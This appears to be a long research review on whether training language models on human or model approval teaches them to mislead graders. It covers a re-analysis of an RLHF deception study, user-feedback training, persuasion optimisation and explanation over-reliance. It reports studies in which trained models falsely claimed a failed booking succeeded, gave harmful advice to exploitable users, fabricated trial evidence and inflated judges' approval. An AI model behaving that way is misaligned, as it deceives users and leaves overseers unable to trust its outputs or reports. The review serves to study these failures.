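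A model that always answers B will be right about half the time if the correct answers are evenly divided between the two letters. Its accuracy then can't improve, so only its arguments can raise its reward. The original model's reported accuracy, around 52% before RLHF and 50% after, is what one would expect from a model that nearly always answers B.

Chandna and colleagues traced the problem to missing information on both sides of the training. During training, the code cut each story to a few hundred tokens before giving it to the model, although the passages average about 5,000. They had GPT-4o check whether each question could still be answered from the shortened text, and it classified about 86–88% as unanswerable. GPT-4o is itself a model judge, but it answered 92–95% of the questions correctly given the full story, so the estimate is probably not far off.

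This leaves little room for improvement. A model that answered the remaining 12–14% of questions perfectly and guessed on the others would be right about 56 or 57% of the time. Clues in the wording of the options could push this somewhat higher. The run on R* did raise accuracy, so if it used the same shortened stories, the model could still learn something from them. But no reward could have trained it to answer well from a tenth of the text.

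The reward models had even less information, because they never saw the story. They received only the question, the two options and the model's answer with its argument, so they couldn't tell real quotations from invented ones and could only judge how plausible the answer and argument sounded. Both the general and the task-specific reward models scored outputs in training without the story, and the task-specific one had also learned from people's verdicts without it.

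Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper doesn't mention either omission. An appendix table does list the reward models' inputs without the passage. But it also leaves the passage out of the reading model's inputs, even though that model received part of it, so a reader could hardly have worked out from the table what was missing.

Together, the two omissions give a simple explanation for the reading result. The model usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise one, so the main remaining way to raise the score was to argue more persuasively. The result fits the theory in the previous section, but it is a much weaker demonstration of how ordinary RLHF behaves, because a developer who wanted a model to answer questions about stories would normally let it read them.

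### What happened when the model could read the story

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the general-reward experiment, giving both the reading model and the reward model access to the full story. Llama-2 can't process more than 4,096 tokens at once, so they switched to Llama-3.1-8B, which can handle about 128,000. They also had the model reason before choosing an answer, whereas the original setup asked for the answer first.

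RLHF now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the reward rose too. Previously, it had raised the reward while making the answers slightly worse. The model also stopped favouring one letter.

Besides changing the length of the story, the rerun used a new prompt for the reward model. The prompt marked which quotations matched the story word for word and included an instruction to give wrong answers low scores. A grader with this prompt is better equipped than one that has only learned which chat replies people like. The 72% therefore shows what RLHF can do when the model has enough information and the grader has both the evidence and some help in checking it, which is more than many real reward models have.

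To separate these changes, Chandna and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one component to measure its effect. They kept the newer model and the new prompts, but shortened the story again for the reading model and withheld it from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which confirms that the story text was responsible for most of the improvement. But the reward hacking they had seen in the original code did not recur.

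Their summary attributes the reward hacking entirely to the missing information, but in that second result, the missing information alone did not bring it back. The newer model or the changed prompts must have contributed, and they didn't test the two separately. They argue that the original finding looks fragile either way, because a different model or a slightly more realistic prompt was enough to remove it.

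Much also depends on how reward hacking is defined. Chandna and colleagues require the reward to rise and true accuracy to fall, while Wen and colleagues require only that the reward improves a lot and accuracy doesn't. Wen and colleagues' own reading model lost just 1.8 points of accuracy with the general reward. If the reward went up in the ablation while accuracy stayed near chance, that run would still be reward hacking by Wen and colleagues' definition, and people might have found its arguments more convincing too, but no human graders looked at them.

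### What the rerun leaves open

The re-analysis covers one of the three training setups. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain with the task-specific reward, though they see no reason it would be immune, since that reward model was also never given the story. Each run took about three days on eight high-end processors, and their academic budget allowed only one run at a time.

The re-analysis also did not repeat the human study, and an improvement in accuracy doesn't show how convincing the remaining wrong answers are. Suppose people accepted 70% of the new model's wrong answers, as they did with the original model after RLHF. With 28% of its answers wrong, about 20% of all its answers would be both wrong and accepted. For the model before training, with 51% of answers wrong and 47% of those accepted, the figure would be about 24%. Fewer wrong answers would be accepted overall, even though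 people would be much more likely to accept any given wrong answer. The 70% is only an assumption, and the true rate for the new model could be far lower.

They made only exploratory checks for programming. The code also shortened the problem descriptions to 384 tokens. This affected about 35% of prompts according to their summary, but roughly 30% according to the section describing the check. The model's programs were also limited to 384 tokens. That limit may have encouraged dense code, which would help explain why graders found the programs hard to read.

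Even so, the programming result is probably more reliable. About two thirds of the problem descriptions were complete, and the reward came from running the program, so a persuasive style alone couldn't earn it. In their LessWrong post, Chandna and colleagues write that they would be somewhat surprised if the cuts explained most of the effect in this task.

The programming reward has a different limitation. Wen and colleagues modelled it on their graders' simple tests, so training on it should produce programs that pass simple tests, including ones that graders write later. This fairly simulates a developer who has only hurried human verdicts, but a developer with a full set of tests would train on those instead. The R* run, which rewarded only programs that passed every test, had a much smaller effect on false positives.

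### The reply

The LessWrong version includes a response from the original authors. They accept that their reward models were flawed but consider the flaws part of the design. They compare the experiment to a model organism, a system that researchers build to study a problem under controlled conditions.

They first argue that many ordinary rewards can be exploited, and that using one doesn't mean a developer intended the exploitation. They never prompted the model to deceive, fine-tuned it on deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded it for deceiving humans. They also point out that the human graders could check the story but the reward model couldn't, so the trained model still had to mislead people under conditions it had not met in training.

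This is a good answer to the accusation that the authors built the deception in, but it doesn't settle whether the training was typical. Even if researchers don't intend to produce deception, their pipeline can work with so little information that its results tell us little about better pipelines. The authors describe intentionality as a spectrum and acknowledge that people may draw the line in different places. Their comparison with a model organism also fits poorly with the paper's claim to study standard practice.

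On the shortened stories, they reply that truncation is common in popular training software, and that although the largest AI companies may have the computing power to train on long texts, many others don't. That may be so, and some shortening was unavoidable with Llama-2. But the stories were cut to a few hundred tokens, far fewer than the 4,096 the model could have processed. This removed the answer to nearly nine questions in ten, which is very different from removing a little background.

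They justify withholding the passage from the reward models by arguing that real supervisors have limited time and can't check a long article for every answer. They also cite earlier debate studies on QuALITY in which the judges couldn't read the passage. Chandna and colleagues respond that those judges had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations. The human graders in the experiment also had more information than the reward models, because they could search the passage for three minutes. A reward model without the passage therefore simulates a weaker supervisor than the one whose approval it was meant to predict.

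Such weak supervisors exist, including web-agent judges that see only the final page and the agent's own account. Agents also sometimes get tasks they can't complete with the information they have. In those cases, the conditions of the reading experiment seem less like a bug, and they suggest what could go wrong when training on the judge's verdicts. Nobody has measured how often the two problems occur together in real training.

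### Which claims survive

The re-analysis offers reasons why RLHF produced misleading outputs, but it doesn't change the finding that they misled people. Graders accepted many more wrong outputs after RLHF, even though they had the full passage or could run the program. They didn't know which model they were judging and worked just as hard on both. The arguments from the reading task also show that a model can learn to mislead people from an automatic reward, without anyone asking it to deceive.

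This experiment does not establish the broader claim that ordinary RLHF makes models better at misleading people. Both reading results come from a reward model that had no access to the evidence and a trained model that was given very little of it. This objection applies less to the programming result, but that result is based on ten graders and a deliberately minimal reward, and nobody has rerun the experiment with complete problem descriptions and room for longer programs.

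Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they note that this has already happened in deployed systems trained on feedback from users rather than ratings from paid annotators. They conclude that the reported effects are probably much larger than standard RLHF training would produce. The rerun supports this conclusion for accuracy in one reading setup, but there is still no corrected estimate for the false positive rate. That would require a model trained with full access to the passage, a reward model with the same access, and a new group of people to grade the answers that are still wrong.

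## Other experiments on training for approval or persuasion

After the re-analysis, Wen and colleagues' experiment is weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. Researchers have also trained models on feedback from users, on how much the models change someone's mind, and on the verdicts of model judges. None of these rewards is a paid annotator's rating, so each result is limited evidence about ordinary RLHF.

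### Feedback from users

Companies have good reasons to train on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, since the feedback is free and a model that pleases users may get more use. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran an early test of what such training could do. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta chat model that already behaved safely in almost all of their tests. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers trained the chat model on the rated conversations, collected new ones with the updated model, and repeated the process.

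One of their four settings closely resembles an agent reporting on its own work. A user asks the chatbot to book a ticket, the booking tool returns an error, and the user can't see the tool's output. The simulated users tended to give negative feedback when the chatbot mentioned the error. After training, the chatbot often falsely told them that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it tried to talk them out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. The false claims fit Lang and colleagues' idea of deceptive inflation, although their theorem doesn't cover written claims.

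In the other settings, the model learned to encourage drug use and theft, play down the risks of harmful choices, and agree with extreme political views. These changes appeared within a few rounds of training. Google's Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also behaved much worse after training.

The simulated users rewarded this behaviour because Williams and colleagues had set them up to give exploitable feedback. The experiment therefore shows that training can find such a weakness, but not how many real people have it. The researchers also tried making only 2% of users exploitable in conversations that resembled therapy. The model learned to recognise those users from descriptions of their character and give them harmful advice, while behaving well with everyone else. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) showed no difference from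 the original model. Chandna and colleagues note that training on user feedback has also led deployed systems to mislead people.

Paid annotators are harder to target because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate its output, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. Williams and colleagues therefore suggest that Wen and colleagues' results with real people are a conservative estimate of the effect of user feedback. The re-analysis weakens that argument, because the missing story text is unrelated to whether annotators are harder to fool than users.

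Changing the training data helped only partly. When a model judge removed conversations it considered harmful, the booking assistant stopped lying about bookings but learned to steer users away from making them, which was harder to detect. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to reduce harmful advice in the therapy setting, even when they made up 75% of the data, but improved the model's scores on the standard tests.

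The training also affected the model's explanations. When the researchers asked a model from the therapy setting to reason privately before replying, it almost always justified the advice that training had rewarded. It usually appealed to the user's wellbeing, and sometimes misread the facts to do so. The researchers had not used this private reasoning in training. A grader who read it to check the advice would find an argument for that advice.

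### Rewards for changing someone's mind

In persuasion experiments, a model has to argue for an assigned position, so it can increase its reward only by arguing better. The reading experiment, with its shortened stories, was close to this situation. Ordinary RLHF also lets a model gain approval by being right, so persuasion experiments are a pessimistic guide to it.

The largest study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK talked with one of 19 language models about a political issue. The model argued for a set position, and participants rated their agreement with it on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. The researchers compared their final opinions with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

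The researchers tried two ways of making models more persuasive. Fine-tuning on successful conversations from an earlier experiment had no significant effect. The other used a reward model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change a person's mind. At each turn, the chat model wrote at least 12 replies and the reward model chose one. With two open Llama models, this added 2.3 points to an average opinion shift of 7.3 points, an increase of about a third. For commercial models, the gain was about 0.6 points. Unlike RLHF, this method doesn't change the chat model itself.

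Hackenburg and colleagues used language models and professional fact-checkers to assess 466,769 claims from the conversations. The prompts and training methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims systematically less accurate.

The most persuasive models gave people a lot of information. Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to be as persuasive as possible. According to the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), the number of checkable claims accounted for roughly half of the explainable variation in persuasion across models. It may account for less of the reward model's effect. Each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points, and the reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation, which would explain only about 0.35 of the 2.3 points.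 This is a rough estimate, because the 0.3 figure comes from comparing prompts, but it suggests that the reward model also selected for something besides the number of claims.

In a comparison from the study that is closer to ordinary training, OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted opinions by 3.5 points more than its August 2024 version. The researchers believe the two are the same size and differ only in how OpenAI trained them after the initial stage. Ordinary commercial training can apparently make a model considerably more persuasive, but OpenAI's methods are not public, so this doesn't show that human ratings were responsible.

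Changing a political opinion is also different from getting a wrong answer accepted. Most political questions have no answer key, and the participants were not trying to catch errors. They also had a conversation, which was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word written message. A grader usually just reads the justification, so the effect on graders could be smaller.

### Invented evidence at the Old Bailey

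Political arguments make it hard to identify exactly what a model has made up. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, avoided this problem by using historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. They trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, to act as prosecutors. Each prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence and three turns to persuade a juror, played by a larger Qwen model, to convict. The reward was the increase in the juror's stated probability of conviction, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

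When the juror started at 10%, the average increase grew during training from 49 to 86 percentage points for the smaller model and from 37 to 86 for the larger one. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The prosecutors also distorted real evidence more often and put more pressure on the juror to change its mind. The smaller model used false information in nearly all trials after training with the sceptical juror that started at 10%, compared with 73% after training with one that started at 50%. Both models also fabricated more in two settings they had not trained on, selling a house and giving nutrition advice.

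False information and misrepresentation were among the tactics most strongly associated with persuading the juror, but so were some legitimate tactics, such as logical argument, and the reward did not distinguish between the two kinds. The study documents a loss of faithfulness to the evidence. It doesn't measure whether the juror's verdicts became less accurate, because the prosecutor always argued for conviction.

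Some of the fabrication may have been error rather than deliberate deception. When Wei and colleagues asked the models whether made-up claims from the trials were true, models further into training accepted more of the same claims. Teaching the models to recognise fabrications worked almost perfectly, but they still used misleading tactics about as often as before. Penalising the models for each misleading tactic cut the number they used by more than half, but made them considerably less persuasive. The penalty reduced coercion more than it reduced distortion of the facts.

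The same model played the juror and identified the fabrications, so the exact counts depend on its judgement, although a rise from one to six is probably too large to be just labelling error. The experiment is good evidence that rewarding belief change can produce false claims without anyone asking for them. It had no human jurors, so it doesn't show whether people would have believed those claims.

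### When preference training added little

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) did measure the effect on people in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, and found little benefit from the final training stage, which most resembles RLHF. They started with a version of Llama-3.1-8B from which another developer had removed most of the tendency to refuse requests. They fine-tuned it on conspiracy websites to remove the remaining refusals, then on persuasive arguments. In the final stage, they used a variant of direct preference optimisation to train it on pairs of arguments for the same claim, one of which had changed readers' minds more than the other.

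The 835 American participants read texts on ten political questions, and each person saw texts from only one source. On the study's scale, the average change in attitude was 0.056 for a neutral text, 0.103 for the model trained only on conspiracy material, 0.178 after fine-tuning on persuasive arguments and 0.185 after the preference stage. That last stage added 0.007, which was not statistically significant. Based on the reported spread of responses, the 95% confidence interval for this gain runs from about −0.05 to 0.06, so a modest benefit is possible, but one as large as the 0.076 gained from fine-tuning is unlikely.

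Hackenburg and colleagues found the reverse, with no significant effect from fine-tuning and a significant effect from the reward model. In Dalmiere and colleagues' study, the preference stage may have added little because it reused the arguments from the fine-tuning stage. They did not preregister the study or report whether the texts became less accurate. Still, their result is a reason not to assume that every round of preference training makes a model more persuasive.

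### Verdicts from model judges

Training on a model judge can reproduce the pattern that Wen and colleagues reported with people. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had Qwen3-4B answer school maths problems, judge its own answers without seeing the correct ones, and train on those verdicts. Its approval rate rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed near 20%. In one run, the share of wrong answers it approved rose from 65% to 91% while the share of right answers it approved stayed at about 96%, so discriminability (d′) fell from roughly 1.4 to 0.5. Judges built on Llama and Gemma models also accepted more of the wrong answers. Training on correctness instead raised accuracy slightly and didn't inflate approval. Zhou had limited the model's reasoning to keep accuracy low. In a run where it could reason and started with 84% of answers right, approval finished only about 9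 points above accuracy. The problem was also smaller in the rerun of the reading experiment, where the model could find the right answer.

Better judges may only make the problem harder to detect. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small models on the scores of judges that either reasoned first or gave a score immediately, and used a stronger model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, as the gold standard. Training on judges that didn't reason eventually lowered the gold-standard scores, even as the training judges' own scores approached the maximum. With reasoning judges, both scores rose, so the training looked successful. But when the researchers read the outputs of one of these models, they found that it was fooling gpt-oss-120b too. The same model beat Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on a creative-writing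 benchmark judged by GPT-4.1.

In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) found that models learn some of a judge's mistakes more broadly than others. In 814 training runs, they taught models with seven or eight billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". When a judge wrongly rewarded an answer, the model mostly repeated that mistake only on the same question. When a judge doubted a whole category of answers, the model generalized much more. One judge rejected 11 of 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, and the model then refused to name 98% of the former capitals it knew. Models also generalized preferences about form. In all eight runs with a grader that rewarded long answers, the model gave longer answers to new questions. A judge's preference for detailed or confident explanations would probably spread in the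 same way, since it is also about form, but the answers in these runs were short and had no explanations.

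## How explanations affect people who check answers

In the training experiments, a model's arguments changed along with its answers, so the results can't show how much an explanation alone affects the people checking them. Other researchers keep the model fixed, have people check its answers with and without an explanation, and compare how often those people judge the answers correctly.

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) used this design for fact-checking. Its 80 participants, from the online research platform Prolific, each judged whether 20 claims were true. Half of the claims were true, and all came from a dataset whose writers had tried to fool other fact-checkers. One group of 16 saw only the claims. A second group also saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs found by a search program. A third saw ChatGPT's verdict and a short explanation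 it had written from the same kind of search results.

Overall, people were right 59% of the time without help, 73% with the paragraphs and 74% with ChatGPT's explanations. They took about 1 minute per claim with the explanations, compared with 2.5 minutes with the paragraphs. But on the 22% of claims where ChatGPT's verdict was wrong, people did worse with its explanation than with no help.

| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
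|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

People who read the explanations accepted 65% of the wrong verdicts, and spent about as long on those claims as on the others. Many said the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the paragraphs, even if the quotation or reasoning was wrong. Others knew nothing about the topic and trusted ChatGPT. Someone who accepted every verdict without reading the explanation would have been right 78% of the time, and people who read the explanations were no more accurate than that.

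When people rejected a wrong verdict from ChatGPT, the most common reason (41%) was that the explanation contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT said it was false that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but its explanation then confirmed both places.

Adding the paragraphs to the explanations didn't fully solve the problem. People who had both took 2.7 minutes per claim, so they evidently read the evidence, but they still accepted 57% of the wrong verdicts. People who had only the paragraphs agreed with 46% of them. With 16 people per group, that gap could be partly chance.

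### Arguments for both sides

Si and colleagues also had ChatGPT argue that each claim was true and, separately, that it was false. The fifth group saw the two arguments side by side, without a verdict. Accuracy rose from 35% to 56% on the claims ChatGPT had originally judged wrongly, and fell from 87% to 73% on those it had judged correctly.

Seeing two explanations instead of one mostly made people warier of accepting ChatGPT's verdicts, without making them noticeably better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. If agreeing with ChatGPT's original verdict counts as accepting it, the group averages give a d′ (sensitivity) of about 0.74 with one explanation and 0.76 with two, while c (the decision criterion) rises from −0.76 to −0.23. On these figures, two explanations produce more correct judgements than one only if ChatGPT is wrong on more than about 40% of claims. If accepting a wrong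 verdict is three times as bad as rejecting a right one, that threshold drops to about 18%, which is below ChatGPT's actual error rate.

People most often sided with the argument they found more convincing, and ChatGPT could argue well for the wrong side. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins. ChatGPT correctly wrote that he ranked fifth when arguing against the claim, but when arguing for it simply stated that he ranked third, and some people believed this. In other cases, ChatGPT could not or would not defend the wrong side, so both arguments reached the same answer, which gave people a useful clue.

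### Separating the explanation from the answer

Everyone in this experiment who saw ChatGPT's verdict also saw an explanation. Some of the over-reliance (accepting an AI system's answer when it is wrong) may therefore have come from the verdict alone.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) showed 308 American adults answers to difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. The answers came from a fictional model called Theta. Each question had a right and a wrong version of the answer, and half the answers were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither.

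| What came with the answer | Accuracy when the answer was right | Accuracy when the answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Accuracy on wrong answers is low throughout because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot had answered correctly. The comparisons between rows are more informative. Adding an explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 11 percentage points and of wrong answers by about 5. These increases did not differ significantly, which fits a lower criterion for accepting any answer. Among people who received a wrong answer, an explanation also reduced the share who said they would probably ask a follow-up question from 65% to 28%.

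Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, measured how much more convincing a false verdict is with an explanation. Their 1,192 participants rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw feedback from OpenAI's GPT-3, and could then revise their ratings. About half the feedback was wrong. One group saw only verdicts, while another also saw explanations.

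A wrong verdict without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation increased these shifts by 0.32 and 0.72 points, or a little over 40%, so most of the combined effect came from the verdict. These figures measure changes in belief and can't be converted directly into the share of answers people got wrong.

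People who did well on a test of careful thinking weren't significantly better protected against deceptive explanations. Those who said they knew more about a headline's topic were, if anything, more easily convinced by deceptive explanations for false headlines. Explanations whose conclusions didn't follow from their premises were less effective at making people believe false headlines.

Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones. That may partly be because an honest explanation can do little to change the rating of someone who already rates a headline correctly. The researchers also selected the explanations for quality and relevance, so an ordinary model's mistakes might be less persuasive. The trivia labels are not fully reliable. One example in the paper treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true, although flight recorders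 are bright orange, so the explanation labeled deceptive is the correct one.

### Longer explanations and confidence

An explanation can also make people more confident without giving them better grounds for it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had participants estimate the probability that a model's answer was right. In the experiment that varied explanation length, 179 people each rated 40 answers to multiple-choice or trivia questions. Each answer came with a long explanation, a short one or none, and always with a statement of how sure the model was. For GPT-3.5, the median lengths of these versions were 115, 34 and 9 words.

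Steyvers and colleagues found that people were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling which were right. The AUROC of their ratings, a measure of how well the ratings separated right answers from wrong ones, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, where guessing would score 0.50. The paper does not report separate accuracies for right and wrong answers. On the multiple-choice questions, people then gave their own answer, and they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they changed the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

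The models' internal probabilities distinguished right from wrong answers with an AUROC of about 0.75 to 0.78, but the confidence of people who read the models' ordinary explanations did so with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Statements such as "I am not sure" did lower people's confidence, so Steyvers and colleagues simulated a system that matches its wording to its internal probability. They did this by keeping only the ratings where the two had matched. These ratings tracked correctness better because the wording now differed between right and wrong answers, which made it evidence in terms of the likelihood ratio.

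### Sources and visible contradictions

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, too, people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones when answers came with links to sources than when they came alone. Adding an explanation to the sources undid much of the benefit for wrong answers, as adding one to Si and colleagues' paragraphs seems to have done. On Kim and colleagues' figures, sources alone give the best overall accuracy if more than about 43% of answers are wrong, while sources with an explanation do better when fewer are wrong.

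Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. People who clicked rejected 37.0% of wrong answers, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't click. Careful people may have clicked more, so this gap may overstate the benefit of reading the sources. All the links were real and relevant, so the study didn't test invented sources, which could do more harm than giving none.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil gave its population as about 213 million and South America's as about 430 million. Those figures make Brazil's share roughly half, but the answer was that it had more than two thirds. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions occurred naturally, so differences between the questions could explain some of the gap.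 But the pattern matches the reasons people gave Si and colleagues for rejecting wrong verdicts. In Wen and colleagues' study, training on approval made such contradictions rarer.

### When explanations make checking cheaper

Explanations don't always increase over-reliance. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people decide whether to check an answer by weighing the effort against the benefit. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task, so people had little reason to use it to check the answer.

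A rough way to write this account is that people check when

w × q × V > C

where w is the probability that the answer is wrong, q the chance that checking would reveal the error, V the value of avoiding it and C the cost of checking.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw the path to it drawn on the maze. When the suggested exit was wrong, the path went through a wall.

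In the first study, with 340 people, the drawn path made no clear difference to over-reliance in small and medium mazes. In the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), it reduced over-reliance and improved overall accuracy. Solving a maze that size takes a lot of work, but it is easy to follow the drawn path and check whether it crosses a wall.

Making the explanation harder to use removed the benefit. When it gave the path as a list of directions ("left, left, up, right"), people relied on wrong suggestions about as much as they did without an explanation. Over-reliance fell to zero when the explanation showed the path as a line that turned blue after crossing a wall, though only 15 people saw that version.

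Another study varied the reward, giving its 114 participants a bonus of either $0.01 or $0.50 for each correct maze. They relied less on wrong suggestions when the bonus was higher. If one suggestion in five is wrong and a check always finds the error, the left side of the inequality is 0.2 cents for the low bonus and 10 cents for the high one. At the researchers' usual participant pay of $4 for 20 minutes, the low bonus would justify less than a second of checking and the high bonus 30 seconds. These times only illustrate the account, because people have reasons besides money to get a maze right.

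The inequality may also explain why explanations did harm in other experiments. A good explanation can lower C, but a fluent one can also make w seem smaller, so people see less reason to check. Participants became less likely to ask follow-up questions in Kim and colleagues' experiment, and more confident in Steyvers and colleagues'. In the maze studies, people had learned in practice rounds that the AI made mistakes, and the researchers had deliberately avoided features that might increase trust, so the explanations mainly reduced the effort of checking.

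The effort of checking can't fully explain why people accept wrong verdicts. In Si and colleagues' study, participants who had both the paragraphs and the explanation spent time reading but still accepted more than half of the wrong verdicts.

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps someone decide only so far as it lets them verify the answer, and that it matters much less whether the explanation reflects how the AI reached that answer. They list 29 experiments and check whether the person and the AI as a team did better than either alone. The team did better in all five experiments with explanations that allowed verification. It did better in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people did just as well when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

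Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification. If they counted an explanation as checkable because it helped, no result could disprove their theory. They therefore make two predictions about a new task, in which people must identify the nearest of three exits from a maze. Drawing only the path to the AI's choice should not help, because that path can be valid even when another exit is closer. People should do better if they see the shortest paths to all three exits, because they can compare them.

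In the original mazes, the explanation was easy to check and a wrong answer always had a visible flaw. The first prediction separates these two properties, because a single path to the wrong exit in the new task is also easy to check but has no flaw. A more precise condition would be that an explanation reduces acceptance of wrong answers when checking it takes much less effort than doing the task and wrong answers rarely come with explanations that pass the check. Researchers can measure both parts beforehand by timing people and by counting how many explanations of wrong answers contain an error that a careful reader can find. If both parts are met and the explanations still don't reduce over-reliance, the condition is wrong.

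A language model's explanation often fails the second part. The model can select true facts that support the wrong answer, such as the quotations about robots and aliens in Wen and colleagues' reading task. Even the three-path explanation depends on the AI drawing the shortest paths honestly. An agent could make its preferred exit look nearest by drawing a needlessly long route to another.

Fok and Weld also caution that a person who accepts a wrong answer hasn't always made a mistake. If an AI is usually right and its errors are hard to find, trusting it may be the best strategy. Si and colleagues' participants would have done well to follow ChatGPT. But this strategy doesn't work for grading an AI's work, because a grader who accepts every output provides no information about which ones are wrong.

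### Reviewing code written by agents

Software maintainers are in a better position to check than most of these participants, because they can read the changed code and run tests, and they may have to maintain the result. In a survey of 239 practitioners, *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) found that most initially trusted agents' pull requests less than human ones. They said that independent reasoning mattered more to them than tests or explanations before they approved an agent's request, and that they were more likely to withhold approval if still unsure. These are self-reports and may not match behavior. Kim and colleagues' participants also said they valued sources, but most of them never opened any.

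Evidence from actual code reviews is mixed. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites one field study in which many agents' pull requests received no review, and automated agents did a substantial share of the reviewing on the rest. People often steered the agent instead of independently reviewing its code. The paper also cites a study of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

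Reviewers may notice some misleading descriptions. Gong and colleagues found that pull requests with badly inconsistent descriptions took an average of 55.8 hours to merge, versus 16.0 for the others. Differences between agents could contribute to this gap, as they did to the gap in acceptance. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* reports that reviewers responded faster to pull requests with well-structured descriptions, but such descriptions did not guarantee a merge. A faster response could mean that the description made checking easier or that the reviewer checked less.

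Merge decisions can't show whether an agent's description helps or misleads reviewers, because they don't show whether the code was right. An experiment would need to give reviewers correct and faulty changes, with and without the description, and count how often they accept faulty changes and reject correct ones. *Plausible Is Not Enough* calls for controlled experiments on related aids, including summaries of where code came from and tests that a person has validated.

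### Putting people and model judges through the same test

If model judges respond to explanations as people do, researchers could use them to test explanations cheaply. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) compares people with model judges on a related task, predicting how a model will answer a follow-up question. When 28 people saw GPT-4's explanation of its earlier answer, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. A model judge that matched people's accuracy but not their rise in confidence would miss the effect that matters most for over-reliance.

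Wen and colleagues' human graders and Zhou's model judges both accepted more wrong answers after the answering models were trained on approval, but they graded different tasks with different evidence, so the results don't show which kind of grader is easier to mislead. *AgentRewardBench* can't show this either, because its ground truth is expert labels. If an agent's account misled an expert, the benchmark would mark a judge wrong for reaching the correct verdict. A fair comparison would give both kinds of grader the same outputs, with and without the same explanations, and check their verdicts against ground truth that doesn't depend on either, such as a hidden test or a database record.

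## How explanations affect model judges

Cai and colleagues had 14 models judge the same answers with and without an explanation, and checked the verdicts against the answer keys of published datasets. The question, answer and evidence stayed the same, so only the explanation could systematically change a verdict.

Each item had an image, a question about it and an answer proposed by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. The images were medical scans, charts, and pictures that tend to make models report things that aren't there. The model got 84 answers right and 96 wrong, and the wrong ones were genuine mistakes. The judges, eight open models and six commercial ones, saw the image but not the correct answer. They chose one of four verdicts, from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct", and Cai and colleagues counted the two favourable verdicts as acceptance.

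GPT-5.4 mini also wrote the explanations, each 80 to 100 words long. A plain explanation was written after the answer to justify it. A chain-of-thought explanation was the reasoning the model had written to reach its answer. A persuasive explanation reworked that reasoning with one of 41 rhetorical techniques, such as a compliment or an expert's endorsement. The controls were a generic text that would fit almost any picture and reasoning borrowed from a different question in the same field.

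| What came with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Change in c |
|---|---|---|---|
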